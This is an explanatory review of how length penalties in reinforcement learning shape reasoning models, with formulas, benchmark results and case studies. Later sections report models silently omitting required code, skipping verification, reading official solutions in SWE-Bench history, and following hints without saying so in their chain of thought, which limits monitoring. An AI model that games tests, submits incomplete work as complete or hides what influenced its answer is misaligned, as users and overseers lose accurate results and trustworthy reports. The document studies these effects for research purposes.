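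Even without the division, most of the reduction in tokens was on easy questions. Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models on 3,200 math problems, with eight rollouts per problem. At *α* = 0.2, the models used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K than models trained the same way without a length penalty, and 22% fewer on the 2024 AIME. Models also have more to cut on easy questions. The original model wrote more than a page when asked what 1 + 1 is, while a model trained with the penalty answered in a few tokens.

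Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealized setting, the best model under their length penalty is as accurate as the best model without it. The proof assumes that the model can put all its probability on a correct answer. A model that is still working on a problem can't yet identify the correct answer, and may need more tokens to improve its chance of finding it. If 1,000 tokens give a 95% chance and 3,000 give 97%, the average reward, using the values in the table, is 0.86 for the short attempt and 0.67 for the long one, so training would favor the slightly less accurate model.

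### Targets and limits

A developer can also name a length in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck added the instruction "Think for *N* tokens" to each training problem, with *N* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

*R* = *correct* − 0.0003 × |*N* − *tokens*|.

L1-Exact deducts 0.3 from the reward when an answer is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than the target. Each extra token therefore raises the reward until the model reaches the target, and a question that needs 300 tokens still gets 3,600 if the prompt asks for them. This teaches the model to follow an instruction about length and doesn't reward brevity itself. The model's average length came within about 3% of the target on math problems, but the error was 20% to 40% on tests outside mathematics.

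The researchers then trained the model further to make a second version, L1-Max, which treats *N* as a ceiling:

*R* = *correct* × clip(*α*(*N* − *tokens*) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If *α* stays at 0.0003 and the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the target, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens and 0.2 at 3,000. Within that range this is a gated charge per token. Unlike L1-Exact, it pays the model to finish early, and L1-Max often matched or beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens.

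A limit is cruder because any rollout that exceeds it gets a reward of 0, even if it was about to reach the right answer, while tokens below the limit don't reduce the reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER*, a study from the chip maker Nvidia, that earlier attempts with such limits lost accuracy because of the training method used with them. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts got 0 on nearly half of the questions, often because all 16 had exceeded the limit, and the model learned nothing from those questions. Later, all 16 rollouts got 1 on close to 40% of the questions.

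In one run, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, although there was no penalty for using up to the limit of 4,000. The researchers attribute this to easy questions, which came to dominate the training data. Another possible cause is that lengths vary between rollouts, so the model can reliably avoid the cutoff only if its average length is well below it. When the researchers replaced questions whose rollouts all scored the same, the model's answers quickly got shorter, then grew again until they used most of the limit.

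The researchers also scaled advantages across the whole batch of questions instead of within each group, and loosened GRPO's cap on how far a single update can raise a token's probability. The cap affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", that models use when they start to reconsider. With all the changes, answers became over 70% shorter and accuracy recovered. More elaborate length penalties in the same recipe only moved the model along the trade-off between length and accuracy. They conclude that the optimization method matters more than the form of the length penalty.

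*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* treats many of these designs as versions of one scheme. It also proposes its own design, in which the reward changes in a single step at a target length.

### Charges on tool calls

A developer can also put a price on an agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program, by adding a term to the flat charge,

*R* = *correct* − *λ* × *tokens* − *κ* × *calls*,

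or by placing both costs behind the correctness gate. With agents, though, it is less obvious what to count. A model might write 50 tokens to open a file and get back 5,000 tokens of text (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). At 0.0001 per token, the call costs 0.005 if the developer counts only what the model writes, and 0.505 if the returned text counts too. If reading the file raises the chance of success by 0.1, the narrower count rewards opening it and the wider one rewards guessing what it contains.

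A penalty on tool calls alone rewards a model for reasoning at length from memory when it could have looked something up, or for packing several commands into one call. If only tokens are penalized, the model gains by looking things up and thinking less about what it finds.

The gate does little to protect checks at the end of a task. Suppose a correct program earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each call, and the agent has made four calls. It estimates that its program has a 90% chance of being correct and that running the tests would raise this to 93%. Its expected reward is 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72, if it submits the program now, and 0.93 × 0.75, or about 0.70, if it tests first. Testing would raise the expected reward only if the penalty were below about 0.029 per call. An equal penalty for every call discourages a test run that would have caught a bug as much as a redundant search.

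### How length can change without any charge

The way a training method averages over tokens can also make a model's answers longer or shorter during reinforcement learning. In its usual form, GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer and about 0.0003 in a 3,000-token one, so training reinforces short correct answers more strongly. It also penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. As a result, correct answers tend to get shorter and wrong ones longer.

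Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by length or by the standard deviation. With these changes, wrong answers stopped getting longer during training. The researchers suggest that this bias may partly explain why the output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this by showing that training on correct and wrong answers together produced longer output than training on correct answers alone, and that wrong answers accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra length.

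In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree about the direction of the effect but dispute the explanation. They object that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more terms to add up. They focus instead on the token that ends the answer. If the advantage is negative, GRPO can reduce its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by making that token less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. If the advantage is positive, stopping becomes more likely.

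Fatemi and colleagues also analyze proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. With a common setting, credit for the final result fades by 5% for each token back from the end. Ignoring the second network's estimates, the total credit is about 20 times the final reward, however long the answer is. If a wrong answer earns −0.5, the average credit per token is −0.01 for 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for 10,000, so a longer wrong answer produces a smaller loss. To test this, they trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned −0.5, so nothing the model wrote could improve the reward, but its answers still got longer as the loss fell.

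These effects can shorten answers without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues, for example, propose a second phase of training on problems the model can at least sometimes solve, which makes its reasoning more concise. Under plain GRPO, the pressure toward shorter answers stops when the model gets every attempt at a problem right, because all the advantages are then zero. A length penalty still favors shorter answers in that case, because the rewards then differ only by length.

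Response length also depends on what is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Under plain GRPO, with no length penalty, its responses shrank almost to nothing as it learned to answer without reasoning. When good reasoning steps were also rewarded, responses grew until training became unstable, unless a length penalty was added, in which case their length settled.

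Arora and Zanette also found that responses got somewhat shorter with *α* set to zero. They suggest this happened because the models had not been trained with reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy.

### What developers disclose about their own models

Moonshot's early 2025 account of Kimi k1.5 is unusually specific, giving both the formula and the stage of training at which the company applied it. The South Korean company Naver gives similar detail in its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). Naver trained its reasoning model with Aggarwal and Welleck's two rewards, using token budgets from 1,024 to 16,384. It first used about 300 steps of L1-Exact to train the model to keep to a budget, then about 100 steps of L1-Max "to greedily reduce the reasoning length when possible".

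Meta's 2026 statement about Muse Spark confirms a "penalty on thinking time" in a major commercial model but gives much less detail. The phrase could describe a flat charge, a gated charge or a comparison with other rollouts, which can reward different kinds of neglect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation explains how customers can use effort settings, but not whether either company charges for reasoning tokens during training or, if so, whether wrong answers are charged too. Moonshot, Naver and Meta all describe charges on the length of reasoning, so their descriptions offer little evidence of how developers charge for an agent's tool calls.

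A model's ability to reason briefly also doesn't show that it was trained with a length penalty. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists eight models, from companies including Anthropic, Alibaba, Nvidia and Tencent, that can adjust how much they reason. The survey also covers many ways to do this without a length penalty, such as prompt instructions, merging two models' weights, or training on examples of concise reasoning.

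A published formula can leave out something that affects answer length. The GRPO formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its number of tokens, while later descriptions of GRPO do. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by length, although PPO's formula does not.

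## When does a shorter chain of thought lose something?

A shortened chain of thought is a problem only if the missing tokens would have been useful. Researchers therefore need to know how much reasoning a task warrants before they can judge what a length penalty has taken away.

### Measuring overthinking

Overthinking is using reasoning tokens that do not improve the answer, or that make it worse. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, was one of the first studies of it. In 2025, Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues described overthinking in agents that write software. A page of reasoning is clearly too much for 2 + 3, but nobody knows in advance the right length for a harder problem, so researchers need a measurable definition of overthinking.

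*ShorterBetter* (2025) defines the optimal reasoning length as the shortest length at which a model reliably gives a sufficiently correct answer, where the researcher sets the thresholds for "reliably" and "sufficiently". This length depends on both the model and the question, and the researchers estimate it from a sample of the model's own answers. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a different best length for each combination of model and task. The best lengths were longer for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning than for ordinary chat models.

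*Critical Thinking* let the models' reasoning vary in length naturally and compared accuracy at different lengths. But a model that is failing to solve a problem will often backtrack and try again, so its wrong answers may be long because it was already failing. In that case, cutting them short would save tokens without making them right. To find out how length affects accuracy, researchers have to vary it themselves.

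Another possible yardstick is how long people take. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two of OpenAI's open-weight models six kinds of reasoning problem that people had also solved. Within each kind, the models tended to reason longer on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. This suggests that the models reason more when a problem is harder, but it can't show that they reason the right amount, because a model that wrote ten times too much about everything would have the same correlations.

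### Too long and too short

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* changed length through training. It trained three small models on math, and one of them on programming too, with different methods and strengths of length control. In many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. One model scored 19.5% on the 2024 AIME competition when trained without a penalty, using over 12,000 tokens per answer. The best penalized version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

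To see why long reasoning did worse, the researchers had the models answer each problem 16 or 64 times and looked at the most common answer. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where single answers were becoming less accurate on average. Two problems with invented numbers show how both can happen.

| | Medium reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
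| Problem A | 90% of answers correct | 60% correct, the rest scattered |
| Problem B | 30% correct, 50% agree on one wrong answer | 45% correct, the rest scattered |
| Chance that a single answer is correct | 60% | 52.5% |
| Problems where the most common answer is correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Long reasoning gets the model closer to the right answer on problem B, but gives it more chances to move away from the right answer on problem A. Medium reasoning is better for someone who asks once, but long reasoning is better if they ask many times and take the most common answer. How much reasoning a task warrants therefore depends partly on how people will use the answer.

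Very short reasoning also produced scattered answers in most of the settings the researchers highlight, but here the model had not yet settled on an answer, so its most common one was often wrong. A length penalty that shortens a chain of thought this much removes reasoning the model needed.

The best length also depends on difficulty. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest test in the study, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest reasoning tried, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. A penalty that removes only waste on an easier test could therefore remove useful work on the AIME.

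Longer reasoning doesn't always help on hard tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. On the simpler tests, more reasoning effort neither helped nor hurt. The researchers conclude that long reasoning hurt only when the questions were complex.

### What higher effort settings buy

Effort settings let researchers change how much a model reasons without retraining it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared the settings of eight models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the models on competition math problems, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), and also analyzed published runs from DeepSWE, another software test.

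To isolate waste, they looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every setting, where the extra spending bought no extra success.

| Model | Test | Cost at "xhigh" relative to "low" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Terminal-Bench | 2.51 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Terminal-Bench | 3.04 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol | SWE-Bench Pro | 4.54 times |
| GPT-5.6-luna | SWE-Bench Pro | 5.34 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSWE | 4.16 times |
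| Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSWE | 5.20 times |

The largest ratio in the study was 42. Much of the extra cost came from additional steps rather than longer thoughts. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol went from an average of 14.7 model calls per task to 28.4, and each call had to process the growing record of the work so far. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. A developer who penalizes only reasoning tokens could therefore end up with an agent that costs more to run, even though it reasons less.

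Sun and colleagues describe effort as a multiplier on computation, whereas Hu and Wang describe it as an upper limit, because changing the effort level barely affected how much their models wrote about simple arithmetic. These findings may not conflict, since the two teams tested different models and there is little extra work to do on short sums.

Developers also train the settings in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an effort value and a penalty per token. Moonshot's commercial model Kimi K3 loses reward in training when an attempt exceeds the problem's token budget. On agentic tasks, the budget includes the text of tool calls, so the penalty covers the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

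The cost ratios show that the extra spending was unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody knows beforehand which tasks a model will solve at every setting. On the full set of tasks, higher effort usually helped. GPT-5.6-luna solved 49.4% of Terminal-Bench at low effort and 70.8% at the highest setting tested. Models asked to choose a setting based on the task description did not consistently do better than random allocation. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a repair whose necessity the customer can't judge even after paying for it.

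In SWE-Bench Pro, some of the benefit of high effort came from reading the official solution, which the project's history could contain. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. The model solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at the highest, but 59.1% at both settings after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access. Under these restrictions, five of the eight models still did better at their highest setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning on, but there were only 44 tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain.

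Higher effort also led to more checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Sun and colleagues point out that the extra checking need not change the result. But these two groups exclude tasks that the model passed at only one setting, where a check could have made the difference. The comparison therefore can't establish that the agent could safely stop checking, even though it shows that many checks were unnecessary.

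A practical response is to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this approach, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at the highest setting did slightly better than starting low and retrying high (79.9% against 76.8%), but cost $6.04 per task instead of $3.80. Both approaches need a reliable way to check the work, which many users don't have.

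### When a penalty removes the reasoning

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a length penalty that went too far. The model reads a record of what a shopper recently viewed and bought, writes a short rationale, and predicts the shopper's next search. Its developers trained several versions from the same starting model.

| Training | Median reasoning tokens | Outputs with visible reasoning | Quality of the predicted search |
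|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| No length penalty | 62 | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Plain length penalty | 0 | 0.2% | 64.8% |
| Penalty only on good predictions, and only above a budget | 42 | 97.4% | 74.0% |

Early in training with the plain penalty, quality reached 72.8% with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens, close to what the model achieved without a penalty using ten times as many. As training continued, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and lost the gain in quality, so a developer who stopped training early could have reported that the penalty worked.

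With the plain penalty, the model learned to write plausible searches that had much less basis in what the shopper had done. The damage was hard to see in the wording, because the score for how well the model expressed the search rose from 0.76 without a penalty to 0.81 with it. But the score for basing the search on the shopper's behavior fell from 0.76 to 0.39, and the score for logic fell from 0.74 to 0.40. The developers explain that a plain penalty gives the same credit for brevity to a short attempt at an obvious request as to a guess at a popular search.

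In a separate experiment, the developers gave a model a written rationale and measured how closely its prediction matched the shopper's actual search, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rationale improved the match by only 0.02 when the next search was obvious, but by 0.08 or 0.09 when the model had to relate a purchase to something else the shopper might need or decide between several interests. This suggests that dropping the rationale everywhere would save tokens and barely affect predictions for obvious requests, but would make predictions worse for the others.

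A length penalty led to longer reasoning, not shorter, when Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models at the Chinese company Tencent for *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*. A reward model scored the models' responses to everyday requests. Without a penalty, the answers grew much longer while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The researchers then penalized answers that were very long or much longer than the reasoning, but did not penalize the reasoning itself. With this penalty, the reasoning grew and the answers ended up shorter than in the run without it.

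RecGPT's developers penalized reasoning and lost it, while Zeng and colleagues at Tencent penalized padding in the answer. The Tencent result doesn't show that the extra reasoning was useful. Under its rules, a model that wrote 300 tokens of reasoning and a 1,500-token answer could avoid part of the penalty by adding 700 tokens of reasoning, whatever they contained. The researchers compared lengths with and without the penalty, but not the quality of the answers. When they trained a model only on everyday requests, with the penalty in place, its reasoning and answers both grew sharply. Mixing in math and science problems kept the growth gradual.

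### Do models give up on the hardest puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles grew, the models reasoned for longer and their accuracy gradually fell. Near the size at which accuracy dropped to almost zero, their reasoning got shorter again, which looked like giving up. The effect was strongest in versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers argued that year over what the pattern meant. The paper described it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how the models' reasoning scales with difficulty.

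*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test treats long solutions as hard ones. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, although each move is easy to work out. If each move took five tokens (an invented figure), listing them all would take more than 160,000 tokens. The critics instead asked for a short program that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models, including OpenAI's o3, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

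The critics call their test preliminary, and it answers only part of the question. A model can know the method and still slip when carrying it out thousands of times, so the test doesn't explain why the reasoning got shorter. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves the tower in stages. A model that stops early only because the full list would be too long should do better when each stage is short, while a model that loses track of the puzzle should still make errors.

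Studies of other tasks give little sign that models generally do less when they are failing. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study of software agents in which failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Hu and Wang found that models reasoned longer on harder arithmetic than on easier arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons. None of these results comes from puzzles near the point of collapse, so they can't settle the original dispute, but they suggest that the shrinking reasoning was not a general response to difficulty.

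Even on the puzzles, shorter reasoning would not by itself be evidence that the models were avoiding effort. A flat length penalty could have taught them to quit hard problems, but a model trained without one could produce the same pattern if it lost track of the problem.

### Telling waste from neglect

A model can save the same number of tokens by cutting waste, skipping checks or giving up. These differ in how the missing tokens would have affected the answer.

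| What the model does | Effect on the chance of a correct answer | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts waste | None, or a gain | Compare accuracy over repeated attempts, on hard tasks as well as easy ones |
| Skips checks | A small average loss, all of it on tasks where the first answer was wrong | Plant errors in the draft and see whether the model finds them |
| Gives up | A large loss on tasks it could have solved | Allow more tokens or a fresh attempt and see whether it succeeds |

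A useful check can look like waste because it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is correct 95% of the time and a check raises this to 98%. The check makes no difference on 97 tasks out of 100. In a test with 44 tasks, like the SWE-Bench Pro sample, it would matter on about one, and the margin of error on a model's score in that sample was about 14 percentage points in either direction. A length penalty could remove the check entirely, and the test results would probably show shorter reasoning but no clear drop in accuracy.

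A model gives up only if it could have done better by continuing. If neither more tokens nor another attempt would help, stopping saves money, and the user loses nothing as long as the model admits it hasn't solved the problem. RecGPT fits this definition of giving up on at least some requests, because versions that kept their reasoning made better predictions. The puzzle programs show that models could solve a 15-disk tower in another form, but not that they could have finished the list of moves if they had kept going.

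## Does brevity learned on mathematics change how a model does other work?

A length penalty that removes only unnecessary text from math answers could still make the model worse at other tasks. Developers can apply the penalty to problems with checkable answers and then release the model to people who want a document proofread or a program reorganized. The same weights produce all of this work, so behavior learned on one kind of task may carry over to another.

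In early 2026, two researchers at MATS, an AI safety research training program, spent two weeks looking for such side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 2,400 math problems that Arora and Zanette had assembled, using the same correctness-gated penalty. The penalty's strength, *α*, was 0.4 in most tests. They also trained a control model on the same problems without the penalty, to separate the penalty's effects from those of extra math practice. For some tests, they also trained Nemotron-Nano-8B and used the 7-billion-weight models that Arora and Zanette had published.

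After training, the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original, and at *α* = 0.4 the model scored about as well as the original on the 2025 AIME. The researchers gave each version only one attempt per problem, so they could have missed a modest drop in accuracy.

Arora and Zanette had already tested their models on two sets of questions outside mathematics, one on common sense and one on logical deduction. Across these and three math tests combined, the larger model could use half the tokens and lose less than 5% of its accuracy. Scores like these can fail to reflect a change in how the model works, so the MATS researchers also read the model's output on two long, tedious tasks.

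### Counting spelling mistakes

In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelling, "independant". Before the math training, it recited the text and checked each word, and it was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training at *α* = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors.

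These figures come from 100 attempts, so the paragraph method accounted for about eight of the 16 failures. If those eight had been correct, accuracy would have been about 92%, close to the original figure. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a change of method, not from more mistakes in applying the old one.

The model chose its method at the start of the chain of thought. The researchers conclude that the penalty affects high-level decisions and that the model appears to anticipate how long a method will take. But training could produce the same behavior even if the model makes no such prediction. When a short correct solution begins by choosing a quick method, training makes that kind of beginning more likely, along with the steps that follow.

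The model carried this shortcut over from mathematics, and it probably would not have learned it if it had been trained on spelling with the same penalty. A correct answer keeps at least 0.6 of its reward, so checking word by word would earn at least 0.94 × 0.6, or 0.56, on average. Checking by paragraph could earn more only if it gave the right count more than 56% of the time, and it may well do worse than that because it skims over single letters.

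When the researchers told the model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. It could still use the slower method but no longer did so by default.

The drop in accuracy is about 2.3 standard deviations, a gap that chance would produce about one time in fifty. That would be decent evidence if this were a single planned test, but the researchers picked the task by hand, and anyone who tries several tasks is more likely to find a gap this large. They also compared the penalized model with Qwen3-4B before any math training, not with the control, so some of the drop could come from the math training itself.

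### Copying code that needed no change

The other task came from the Aider refactoring benchmark, a programming test. The model receives the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It has to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other methods that use it, and return the complete working code. The researchers compared the original Qwen3-4B, the control, and a heavily penalized version trained for 100 steps at *α* = 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6. Each model made 50 attempts at every task.

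On two of the tasks, the penalized model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out all the later methods. None of those methods used the moved function, so the model only had to copy them.

The researchers then reordered the methods so that a later one needed editing, and the model's performance recovered completely. It could evidently still write out a long program and work out which other methods the change affected. The omissions seem to come from a habit of ending the answer once nothing is left to change.

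The researchers call this a nuanced form of laziness, because the model makes every edit that matters and leaves out only code that already exists. This reading is generous, since the instructions asked for the full code and a user who replaced the old file with the new one would lose working methods. The same omissions would be harmless in a tool that changes only the relevant lines of a file.

The model cut tokens from the answer itself, not from the reasoning before it. The final answer to a math problem is usually short, so a model saves tokens mostly by reasoning less. But the MATS penalty counted every token the model wrote, including the answer. A penalty on reasoning tokens alone might not have led the model to leave out methods, but we can't tell from this experiment.

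The researchers also had a second language model read the chains of thought for signs that the first model was going to leave methods out, but it couldn't detect any. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have missed the omissions, but would have found them with a simple comparison of the old and new files.

This test is better controlled than the spelling one because it includes a model with the same math training and no penalty. The match isn't exact, since the penalized model trained for 160 steps and the control for 100. The two tasks also drew attention because accuracy had dropped so much on them, so they are examples of how a penalized model can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

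### Ordinary requests and refusals

The researchers found no such change in everyday conversation. They took 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real messages to chatbots, and had a language model compare the penalized model's answers with the control's on four kinds of problem: confident falsehoods, confused reasoning, an inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information. The two models did about equally well on all four.

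The test used only 100 requests, so it could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. Chat requests also rarely involve long mechanical work, which is where the shortcuts had appeared. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the penalty had a large effect on everything the model wrote.

Refusals did become shorter. The researchers gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception, and sorted the responses into compliance, refusals with an explanation, and terse refusals. In all three penalized models, terse refusals became more common and explained refusals less common. The reported statistics imply that terse refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the model from Arora and Zanette, and 3 for Nemotron. These differences are 3.5, 7.1 and 2.4 standard deviations, and the large number of requests makes them more certain than the spelling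 result.

The models' compliance rates barely changed, and the direction varied between models, so the penalty mostly affected how they refused. Losing the explanation for a refusal is worse for users, but it is a much smaller change than having the model refuse more requests or help with more fraud.

### Do penalized models admit to using a hint?

Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the text reveals what influenced the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties as one reason to expect such monitoring to get harder, because they reward the model for compressing its reasoning.

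To test for this, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Arora and Zanette found that models trained with their length penalty acknowledged the hint less often. The MATS researchers reached the opposite conclusion, largely because the two pairs counted acknowledgements differently.

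Arora and Zanette searched the chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. The MATS researchers used a stricter test, in which a language model judged whether the chain of thought said that the answer depended on the hint. Suppose a model notes the professor's opinion, writes that it should reason independently, and then gives the professor's answer. The keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the MATS test would not.

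The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example of 100 answers that switched to the hint, 60 mention the hint before training, and 20 of those say the answer depends on it. After training, 45 mention the hint, and 30 of those say the answer depends on it. This could happen if the model shortens its chain of thought by leaving out remarks in which it would have mentioned the hint and then set it aside.

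To check that the choice of measure was responsible, the MATS researchers applied both measures to the models Arora and Zanette published. When they counted mentions, they reproduced the earlier results to within the margin of error for all but one model. When they counted admissions, for every kind of hint the rate rose as the penalty got stronger. The results also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They mostly put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

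Admissions also rose in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron. The more a model had shortened its reasoning on math problems, the more often it admitted using a hint, and the relation was roughly linear. This may be because the original model was already more likely to admit using a hint when its chain of thought was short, and the penalty made short chains more common. The researchers tested this by taking the original model's admission rate at each length and calculating what the overall rate would be if only the lengths had changed. For the most heavily penalized model, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained, and they have no convincing account of that part.

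They then asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input to the answer. They worded the question in two ways, so that admitting the influence meant answering yes to one version and no to the other, and a model that always said yes would earn only half the points. When the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, penalized models admitted its influence more often. The difference remained when the penalized models read the original model's chain of thought instead of their own. In that case, though, they were judging another model's text, so a higher score may show only that they are more likely to see a hint's influence in a text.

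Both findings about hints could be correct, and which one matters depends on the use. An explicit admission is better evidence of honesty, since a model that claims to ignore the professor and then follows him is misleading its reader. A mention without an admission still tells a careful reader that the hint was there. Neither measure covers everything a monitor needs to know. After penalized training, Qwen3-4B admitted more often to using hints, but its reasoning gave no sign of the methods it left out of the code.

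Models often write "wait" when they begin to reconsider. In the math training, the longest correct rollouts used the word more often per token than the shortest ones, so the penalty favored less reconsidering, and the rate of "wait" on math problems fell. This change did not carry over to the hint questions, where the penalized model and the control wrote "wait" at about the same rate in answers that followed the hint.

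### Sentence types outside the training

The spelling and coding tasks differ from math problems in so many ways that it is hard to say how far the habit has spread. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured this on a smaller scale, using pairs of English phrases with the same meaning but different lengths. For example, "knew the answer was wrong" is one token shorter than "knew that the answer was wrong", and both are good English.

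The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. A correct sentence earned a reward of 1, and each token reduced the reward by 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, whether or not the sentence was correct. The training included three kinds of phrase with a shorter and a longer form, such as the one above, and a control in which both forms were the same length. Half of the runs also had a drift penalty, a deduction for moving too far from the starting model, as in RLHF. They ran each combination of token deduction and drift setting three times, for 24 runs in all.

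When both forms are correct, only the charge for length and the drift penalty affect the choice between them. In theory, training with both should end with

ln(*p*short / *p*long) = ln(*q*short / *q*long) + *λ*Δ / *β*,

where *q* is the original probability of each form, *p* is the probability after training, *λ* is the charge per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and *β* is the weight on drift. The researchers used *β* = 0.04. If a model starts out using each form half the time and the shorter form saves one token, the formula predicts that it will use the shorter form 56% of the time at the smallest charge, 68% at the middle one and 92% at the largest. As *β* approaches zero the last term grows without limit, so with no drift penalty the preference for the shorter form can keep strengthening for as long as training continues.

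The results broadly followed this pattern. Without the drift penalty, the model almost always used the shorter form at every charge above zero, including over 98% of the time for the two trained phrases with an optional "that". With the drift penalty, its preference for the shorter form rose more gradually as the charge increased.

Clark and colleagues then tested six kinds of phrase that the training had not covered, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the shorter and longer versions of a sentence.

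| Shorter and longer form | Similarity to the training | Did the length charge increase the preference for the shorter form? |
|---|---|---|
| "so we could" / "so that we could" | close | yes |
| "sure the door" / "sure that the door" | close | yes |
| "the old house's roof" / "the roof of the old house" | distant | only without the drift penalty |
| "a branch hit it" / "it was hit by a branch" | distant | no |
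| "to catch the train" / "in order to catch the train" | distant | no |
| "all the cookies" / "all of the cookies" | distant | no, the original model already preferred the shorter form |

Brevity spread reliably to new phrases with an optional "that", but rarely beyond them. Leaving out the last row, which couldn't have shown much of an increase, it spread to one of the three distant cases, and that effect disappeared when the drift penalty was on. The model seems to have learned mainly to drop "that", with only a weak general tendency to use fewer tokens.

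This makes it somewhat surprising that a penalty on math problems affected proofreading and programming. The drift penalty may be part of the reason, since the MATS researchers gave it a weight of 0.001, far below 0.04. The two setups differ too much for a direct comparison, though. Another possibility is that a broader habit carried over, such as looking for a quicker method, which math problems exercise and sentence writing does not.

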